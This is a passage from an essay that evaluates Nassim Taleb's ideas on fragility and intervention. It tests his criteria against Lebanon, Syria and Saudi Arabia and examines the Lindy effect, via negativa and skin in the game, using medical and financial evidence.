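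Research on foreign-imposed regime change mostly supports Taleb. Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free* (2013), examined 70 twentieth-century cases and found that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough to produce democracy. Success was likely only where a country was already fairly developed, socially homogeneous and experienced to some degree with representative government. In a brief for the Belfer Center, they add that weak or poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterward.

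In Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, Downes also reports that more than 40% of states have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change. That figure measures gross harm. Some of those states would have had a civil war anyway, so the net harm must be smaller, though it could still be large.

Peacekeeping has a better record. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared civil wars that ended with and without peacekeepers, and estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. They tended to go to the harder cases, so a raw comparison would understate their effect. In *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied civil wars in Africa and found fewer battle deaths where the United Nations had sent more armed troops. They found no such reduction where it had sent more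 police or unarmed observers.

Fortna's result is evidence against a simple reading of Taleb and Blyth, which would suggest that peacekeepers store up worse violence for later by suppressing it now. A likely reason is that two armies under a ceasefire each fear a surprise attack, and troops standing between them reduce that fear, much as the Clearing House's audit reassured Metropolitan's depositors. An autocrat's police, by contrast, silence complaints without removing the reasons for them.

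### Lebanon and Syria

In *The Calm Before the Storm*, a Foreign Affairs article, Taleb and Treverton (2015) tried to give analysts a way to check whether a country is fragile. Gregory Treverton chaired the US National Intelligence Council. They named five sources of fragility: centralized government, an undiversified economy, high debt, a lack of political variability, and no record of surviving big shocks. They argued that a country with two of these is more than twice as fragile as a country with one.

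Their leading example contrasted Syria with its neighbor Lebanon. Syria had looked stable until 2011 and then collapsed into civil war, while turbulent Lebanon had "so far proved robust", even as refugees poured in. Lebanon's rate of violent death in 2013 was lower than that of Washington, D.C. Others were also impressed by Lebanon's resilience, though Salem's *Seven Reasons Why Lebanon Survives* also gave three reasons why it might not survive.

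Taleb and Treverton did not go through all five criteria for either country. The table below does so, adding facts that they left out.

| Source of fragility | Lebanon around 2014 | Syria before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized government | Weak state, with power shared between sects | Tight control by the Baath Party |
| Undiversified economy | Reliant on banking, property, tourism and money from abroad | Dominated by the state, with oil an important source of revenue |
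| High debt | Public debt above 130% of GDP | Public debt around 30% of GDP |
| Lack of political variability | Frequent crises, but much the same leaders | One family in power since 1970 |
| No record of surviving shocks | Had survived a civil war, an assassination in 2005 and a war in 2006 | No comparable recent shock |

The omission of Lebanon's debt, which was among the highest in the world, is serious because Taleb and Treverton call debt "perhaps the single most critical source of fragility" and count it against Greece, Japan and France. They were also inconsistent about Italy, where they found no signs of fragility although its public debt was much larger than France's as a share of GDP.

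They also judged Lebanese politics too favorably. They use "political variability" to mean regular changes of government and direction, as when Britain switches between Labour and the Conservatives. Lebanon was disorderly, but it had little turnover of this kind. When the article appeared, the country had been without a president for more than seven months, its parliament had twice extended its own term, and the same speaker had presided since 1992.

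In the autumn of 2019 Lebanon's financial system failed. Banks restricted withdrawals, and in March 2020 the government defaulted on its foreign debt. The World Bank estimated that GDP fell from about $55 billion in 2018 to $33 billion in 2020, and ranked the crisis among the ten worst in the world since the mid-nineteenth century, and possibly among the three worst. It later estimated that the economy shrank by nearly 40% in real terms between 2019 and the end of 2024, and that poverty in the areas it surveyed rose from 12% in 2012 to 44% in 2022. The currency lost more than 98% of its value.

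The cause closely fits Taleb and Blyth's mechanism. From 1997, the central bank held the Lebanese pound at about 1,500 to the dollar. It got the dollars it needed by paying banks high interest rates, and the banks in turn attracted deposits from Lebanese people at home and abroad. The fixed rate made the deposits look safe while hidden losses grew behind them. When new money slowed, the central bank could no longer sustain this. Street protests in October 2019 and the pandemic made things worse, but they were catalysts rather than the cause.

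Taleb and Treverton could have warned of Lebanon's collapse if they had applied Taleb's theory of suppressed volatility to the country's currency and banks. Instead, they took its political volatility for strength and overlooked about seventeen years of artificial financial calm. To that extent, they misapplied the theory. But they also claimed that moderate volatility in a country's recent past is the best indicator of its future stability, and for Lebanon that indicator wrongly predicted stability.

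Lebanon also counts against Taleb's stronger claim that it is "always very good to have a weak state," which he made to Global Observatory when explaining why Lebanon was more stable than Syria. A weak state is less able to oppress people, but it is also less able to remove a known danger. Lebanese officials left some 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in a warehouse at Beirut's port for nearly six years, until it exploded in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people.

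Lebanon did not return to civil war, despite the financial collapse, the explosion and a war between Israel and Hezbollah that killed about 4,000 people in Lebanon by the end of 2024. If robustness means only that a state avoids breaking up in violence, Taleb and Treverton were right about the decade that followed. Few Lebanese who lost their savings would accept such a narrow definition, and most depositors still did not have full access to their money by late 2025.

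Syria was easier to judge, since its war was almost four years old when the article appeared. Taleb's 2007 remark deserves more credit. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for nearly ten more years after the article, with help from Iran and, from September 2015, the Russian air force. Rebels launched an offensive in late November 2024, and the government fell in less than two weeks, on December 8. The offensive was the catalyst, but the regime's army was hollow and its allies were weakened or busy elsewhere. This is how Taleb would expect a fragile regime to end, though no one could have used the five criteria to predict whether it would take one year or ten. Violence continued after Assad's fall. In 2025 there were mass killings of Alawites on the coast and heavy fighting in the southern province of Suwayda.

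Saudi Arabia is a fairer test, because its crisis had not yet come when Taleb and Treverton wrote. They called it "an easy call" as a fragile state and warned that a $30 fall in the price of oil would do much more than twice the damage of a $15 fall. Oil dropped from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in January 2016. The kingdom ran large deficits and cut spending, but the monarchy survived. The country was centralized and dependent on oil, and it had no political variability. But it entered the slump with very little debt and large foreign reserves, advantages Lebanon lacked when its own foreign money dried up.

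## What rules does Taleb draw, and do they work?

Governments, and sometimes doctors, have to decide whether to intervene without good trials to guide them. Taleb offers several rules of thumb for such decisions.

### The burden of proof

In chapter 21, Taleb states what he calls the first principle of iatrogenics: "we do not need evidence of harm" to regard a drug or an unnatural procedure as dangerous. *Antifragile Summary and Book Notes* (Pearson, 2013) quotes this passage and Taleb's reason for it, which is that the harm is often delayed and hidden. A harmful drug and a harmless one may therefore look the same when a doctor first prescribes them. Taleb requires anyone who wants to intervene to show that the intervention is safe, but he presumes that what nature does is "rigorous until proven otherwise."

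The blogger jacktlab, in an essay also titled *Antifragile*, applies this to Vioxx, a painkiller that caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease before Merck withdrew it in 2004. Patients could gain at most relief from joint pain, while the possible harm had no such limit, so jacktlab concludes that anyone could have known in advance not to take it. But the same argument would have ruled out aspirin, which doctors found, decades after it went on sale, also helps prevent heart attacks.

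The burden of proof would have mattered more in 2000, when a trial of about 8,000 people found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen must protect the heart and kept selling Vioxx for four years, until another trial confirmed the danger. If the burden had been on Merck, the ambiguous result would have counted against Vioxx until the company settled the question.

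The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that many unintended effects are welcome. If unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, not knowing them is no reason to avoid intervening. Kevin Corcoran, a healthcare consultant, replies in Econlib's *Unintended Consequences Applied* that there are more ways to make a complex system worse than to make it better. In a second Econlib post, Corcoran imagines being locked with a feverish stranger in a warehouse that holds every drug in the world. An untrained helper who tried some of the drugs would be far more likely to hurt the patient than to cure him.

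The biologist Ronald Fisher worked out a version of this reply in 1930. Suppose an organism has n traits and is at a distance d from the best possible combination of them. The chance that a random change of size r brings it closer is about

P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a tiny change, P is close to 50%, as Hirschman's objection would suggest. For a change of size 2 at a distance of 10, P is 16% with 100 traits and only about 2% with 400. But if the organism with 100 traits starts at a distance of 40, P rises to 40%. Random changes are therefore a worse bet the better adjusted a system already is, which fits Taleb's view that doctors should gamble on the very sick and leave the nearly healthy alone.

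How far the reply holds depends on what selection has adjusted a system for. Evolution favored having children and raising them when food was scarce, not comfort at eighty. Chemists also don't choose drugs at random. Corcoran thinks policymakers know only the equivalent of first aid, such as protecting property and keeping laws stable, but the reply is weaker still for an economy, because no long contest among thousands of economies has tuned the present one as evolution tuned the body.

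One of Corcoran's readers raised a different difficulty, asking what medieval physicians should have done, given that modern doctors learned from their attempts. A rule against acting without proof would stop anyone from getting that proof. Taleb would answer that people should experiment on a small scale, where mistakes do little harm. A later paper on the precautionary principle, by Taleb (2014) and several co-authors, also narrows the rule. It places the burden of proof on the proposer only in "extreme situations", when an action may cause severe harm to the public or the environment. That is easier to defend than the principle in chapter 21, because doctors can learn from one patient's bad reaction, while some kinds of damage to a whole society leave nobody to learn from them.

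### The Lindy effect

Taleb gives the benefit of the doubt to things that have lasted. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some non-perishable things, such as books and practices, to have a longer expected future the longer they have already survived. It follows from a particular pattern of lifetimes, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond age t is

P(T > t) = (t₀/t)^α

where t₀ is the shortest possible lifetime and α measures how rare long lifetimes are. Among the things that reach age t, total lifetimes again follow a Pareto distribution, now starting at t, and their mean is αt/(α − 1). Subtracting the t years already past leaves an expected remaining life of

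t/(α − 1), for α above 1.

If α is 2, the expected remaining life equals the present age, so a book that has been in print for 40 years has an expected 40 years to go. Taleb puts this too strongly when he writes that books ten years old "will be around for ten more". A few very long-lived books pull up the average, and only a quarter of ten-year-old books last another ten years, while half go out of print within about four. The effect disappears if things fail at the same yearly rate whatever their age, which Taleb allows for.

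None of this says whether an old practice is any good. Taleb bridges the gap by assuming that whatever survives must serve "some (mostly hidden) purpose", and bloodletting is the obvious counterexample. Greek physicians were bleeding patients by about 400 BC, and doctors still did so in 1799, when they took at least five pints from the dying George Washington, as Farnam Street's *Iatrogenics* recounts. With α at 2, the practice then had an expected 2,200 years ahead of it. Within about a century, doctors had given it up for nearly everything. One early blow came from the Paris physician Pierre Louis, who reported in 1835 that 44% of pneumonia patients died when doctors bled them in the first four days, compared with 25% when they began later. (Louis did not assign patients at random, so the first group may have been sicker.)

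This one failure shows that a practice's age is weak evidence of its merit, though it cannot refute a claim about averages. Two of Taleb's rules also conflict in Washington's case. Elisha Dick, the youngest of the three doctors at the bedside, opposed further bleeding and wanted to cut an opening in Washington's windpipe so that he could breathe. The others refused to try such an unfamiliar operation. The Lindy effect favored bleeding, whereas Taleb's advice to take large risks with the gravely ill favored the operation, which might have saved Washington.

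In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Taleb called it a mystery how professionals could do harm for so long "in the name of knowledge and get away with it." Doctors probably got away with it because most patients recovered from most illnesses anyway and gave them credit, and because a doctor who bled a patient to death survived to treat others the same way. Taleb writes that ideas survive because the people who hold them survive. That is a good reason to trust an old staple food, since people who ate a poisonous one would have died out, but it doesn't support a treatment that harms patients rather than the doctors who believe in it.

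The test also fails to detect slow harm. People have used tobacco for thousands of years, and most of those it kills have already raised children. The Lindy effect is therefore least reliable for delayed, hidden harm, the kind that worries Taleb most.

Taleb's later book *Skin in the Game* has a more careful version of the rule, which Arnold Kling quotes on Econlib: an idea's life expectancy grows the longer it has lasted "without being falsified". Under this version, an idea's age should count only if people had a fair chance of finding it wrong, and before Louis hardly anyone had counted deaths among patients who were bled. But in a note in Fooled by Randomness' *Opacity*, Taleb also uses the classics as a test, surmising that a finding in psychology will not replicate or generalize unless it has an antecedent in them. Bloodletting would meet that condition, because it has antecedents in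 Hippocrates and Galen.

### Removing before adding

Via negativa means improving a system by removing things rather than adding them. A new drug may have side effects that nobody foresees, but giving up something foreign to human evolution, such as tobacco smoke, is unlikely to have any. In a passage quoted in Value Investing World's *Nassim Taleb quote* (2013), Taleb suggests that advice not to smoke was the greatest medical contribution of the previous sixty years. He cites the physician Druin Burch's estimate that the harm from smoking is about equal to the combined benefit of all medical interventions since the war.

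Richard Doll and colleagues followed some 34,000 male British doctors for fifty years and found that smokers died about ten years earlier than men who had never smoked. Those who quit at fifty regained about six of those years, far more than a statin gives a healthy person. Taleb says companies neglect this kind of improvement because they earn nothing when people avoid sugar or cigarettes. Adding a treatment can still help people remove a harm, since nicotine patches and gum raise a smoker's chance of quitting by about half.

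But removal is also an intervention. Tonsillectomy, the book's main example of needless treatment, and bloodletting both take something out of the body. Taleb avoids this problem by recommending only the removal of things "not seasoned by our evolutionary history". Under that condition, a thing's age matters more than whether one adds or removes it, so via negativa has the same problems as the Lindy effect.

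The condition is also easy to overlook when applying the rule to politics. In a review of *Antifragile*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes the rule to mean that repealing old laws will probably do more good than adding new ones. But an old law has passed the test of time that Taleb applies to everything else.

Japan's experience with whooping cough shows that removing a safeguard can cause harm. In 1974, when most Japanese children received the vaccine, the country had 393 cases and no deaths. The government suspended vaccination early in 1975 after two infants died following their shots. Vaccination soon resumed, but for older children, and many parents avoided it. In 1979 Japan had more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. The vaccine was a recent, artificial addition with visible side effects, so someone applying via negativa literally would have approved of the suspension.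 Whooping cough had become so rare that parents could easily forget what the vaccine was for. In 1981 Japan switched to a purified vaccine with milder side effects, and cases fell again.

### Skin in the game

Taleb also wants interveners to have skin in the game, meaning they bear a share of the harm if their decisions go wrong. His model is the law of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, under which a builder was to die if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, call this "the best risk-management rule ever." A builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector and can save money on them without being noticed. The penalty need not be death, as long as it is severe enough to deter.

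Taleb and Sandis explain with a simple model why people without such exposure hide tail risks. Suppose a fund manager keeps a share γ of each good year's profit, averaging G, and leaves after the first bad year without paying for the loss. If each year is good with probability F, the manager's expected pay is

γ × G × F/(1 − F)

because F/(1 − F) is the average number of good years before a bad one. The size of the loss does not appear. If F is 0.9, G is 1 and γ is 20%, the manager can expect nine good years and total pay of 1.8. With a loss of 10 in the bad year, the client ends up 2.8 worse off on average. If the manager finds a strategy that raises F to 0.95 but loses 25 when it fails, his pay rises to 3.8 and the client's average loss grows to 9.8.

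Exposure to loss also removes people who keep making mistakes. Taleb and Sandis give the example of bad drivers, who eventually crash and stop endangering others. This works even on people who honestly misjudge the risk, but it may take a long time, and the first crash may kill someone else.

They call skin in the game "certainly necessary" but perhaps not sufficient, and note that overconfident chief executives sometimes take more risk when their own money is at stake. Evidence from the 2008 crisis supports this. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks did no better in the crisis, and possibly worse, when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests. Many of those executives lost fortunes on their own stock. They seem to have believed in the risks they took, so the threat of losing money would have done little to deter them.

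In medicine, however, fear of punishment can make doctors intervene more. Taleb and Sandis say surgeons have skin in the game because they lose reputation and future earnings after visible malpractice. A lawsuit adds a more direct penalty. But a doctor who misses a tumor is much more likely to be sued than one who orders a needless scan, so the safest choice for the doctor is to test, which critics call defensive medicine.

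Defensive medicine is hard to measure because nearly every American patient can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US military. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families and military retirees can sue in either place, so the researchers used them to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied base hospital closures, which forced active-duty patients to use civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

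NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes research in which Frakes and Gruber used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, concentrating on hospital inpatients. By both methods, patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. They had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, but they did not consider the question settled.

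So legal liability probably does lead to some treatment that patients don't need, but the effect is modest, and fear of lawsuits cannot explain most overtreatment. The effect could be larger or smaller outside the military, because military doctors are more likely to be on a salary and their active-duty patients are healthier than most people. The result also casts some doubt on the word "necessary", since care was apparently no worse without the threat of a lawsuit. It doesn't settle that point, because the doctors still had reputations to lose.

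Taleb partly concedes the problem in *Skin in the Game*. In a passage that the writer Eliason excerpts, Taleb says a doctor's legal risk is immediate while the patient's long-term risks are hidden, and that nobody can correct this directly. He proposes that patients avoid treatment when they are only mildly ill, which leaves the decision with the person who will bear the harm.

Better-designed liability might still help. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that obstetricians performed fewer procedures, with fewer complications, in American states that made each defendant pay only for their own share of the fault. Before these reforms, a hospital or another defendant could end up paying for a doctor's mistake. Caps on damages, which reduce what a careless doctor can lose, had the opposite effect. A cesarean can injure a patient quickly and visibly, so a doctor can be sued for operating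 as well as for waiting. Skin in the game reduces overtreatment only if doctors are liable for needless interventions as well as for failing to intervene when they should.

### Farnam Street's version

Many people know the idea from Farnam Street, whose article keeps much of Taleb's account. It attributes needless intervention to people's failure to consider second-order effects (the consequences of consequences), their distance from the results, a bias for action, and a lack of skin in the game. It clearly defines naive interventionism as intervening with no idea of the break-even point. This definition applies to managers at least as well as to surgeons. Farnam Street's example is a company that feels it must respond to a competitor's new product.

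Farnam Street allows intervention when the benefits "visibly outweigh the negatives", such as when it saves a life. Similarly, in chapter 21, Taleb would use medicine only when the payoff is very large and visibly exceeds the potential harm. But Farnam Street adds its own rule that the benefits must be "orders of magnitude higher" than those of leaving things alone. The Week's version of the article, *Our iatrogenics problem*, omits this rule.

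This would forbid penicillin, which Taleb cites as a drug worth taking. Robert Austrian and Jerome Gold reported in 1964 that once the bacteria had reached the blood, fewer than one in five patients survived pneumococcal pneumonia without treatment, compared with more than four in five on penicillin. That is about a fivefold improvement, which is less than the tenfold needed for a single order of magnitude. No treatment could achieve a tenfold improvement for an illness that more than a tenth of patients survive untreated, because survival would have to exceed 100%.

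Perhaps Farnam Street meant that the benefits should be orders of magnitude greater than the harm. Penicillin would easily pass, since fatal reactions to it are very rare. But a drug that prevented heart attacks in 30 people out of 1,000 and did equally serious harm to 5 would fail, even though it would spare a net 25 people serious harm. Requiring a wide margin makes sense when nobody knows how large the harm might be, but when trials have measured the harm, the requirement only prevents useful treatment.

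Farnam Street's article also omits Taleb's warning about doing too little, and tells readers that often "the best course of action is nothing at all." *Taleb on Burkeanism and Non Naive Interventionism* (Blackman, 2013) reproduces a passage in which Taleb writes that people will certainly misinterpret his message for a while, as happened with his book *Fooled by Randomness*. That book argued that life is more random than people think, but journalists reported it as saying that everything is random. Taleb walked out of a radio studio when the interviewer told him that this distinction was too complicated.

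Taleb is partly to blame for the misreading of *Antifragile*. In his first principle of iatrogenics, he tells readers to suspect a drug even without evidence that it causes harm, and the principle doesn't cover what happens to patients who go without the drug.
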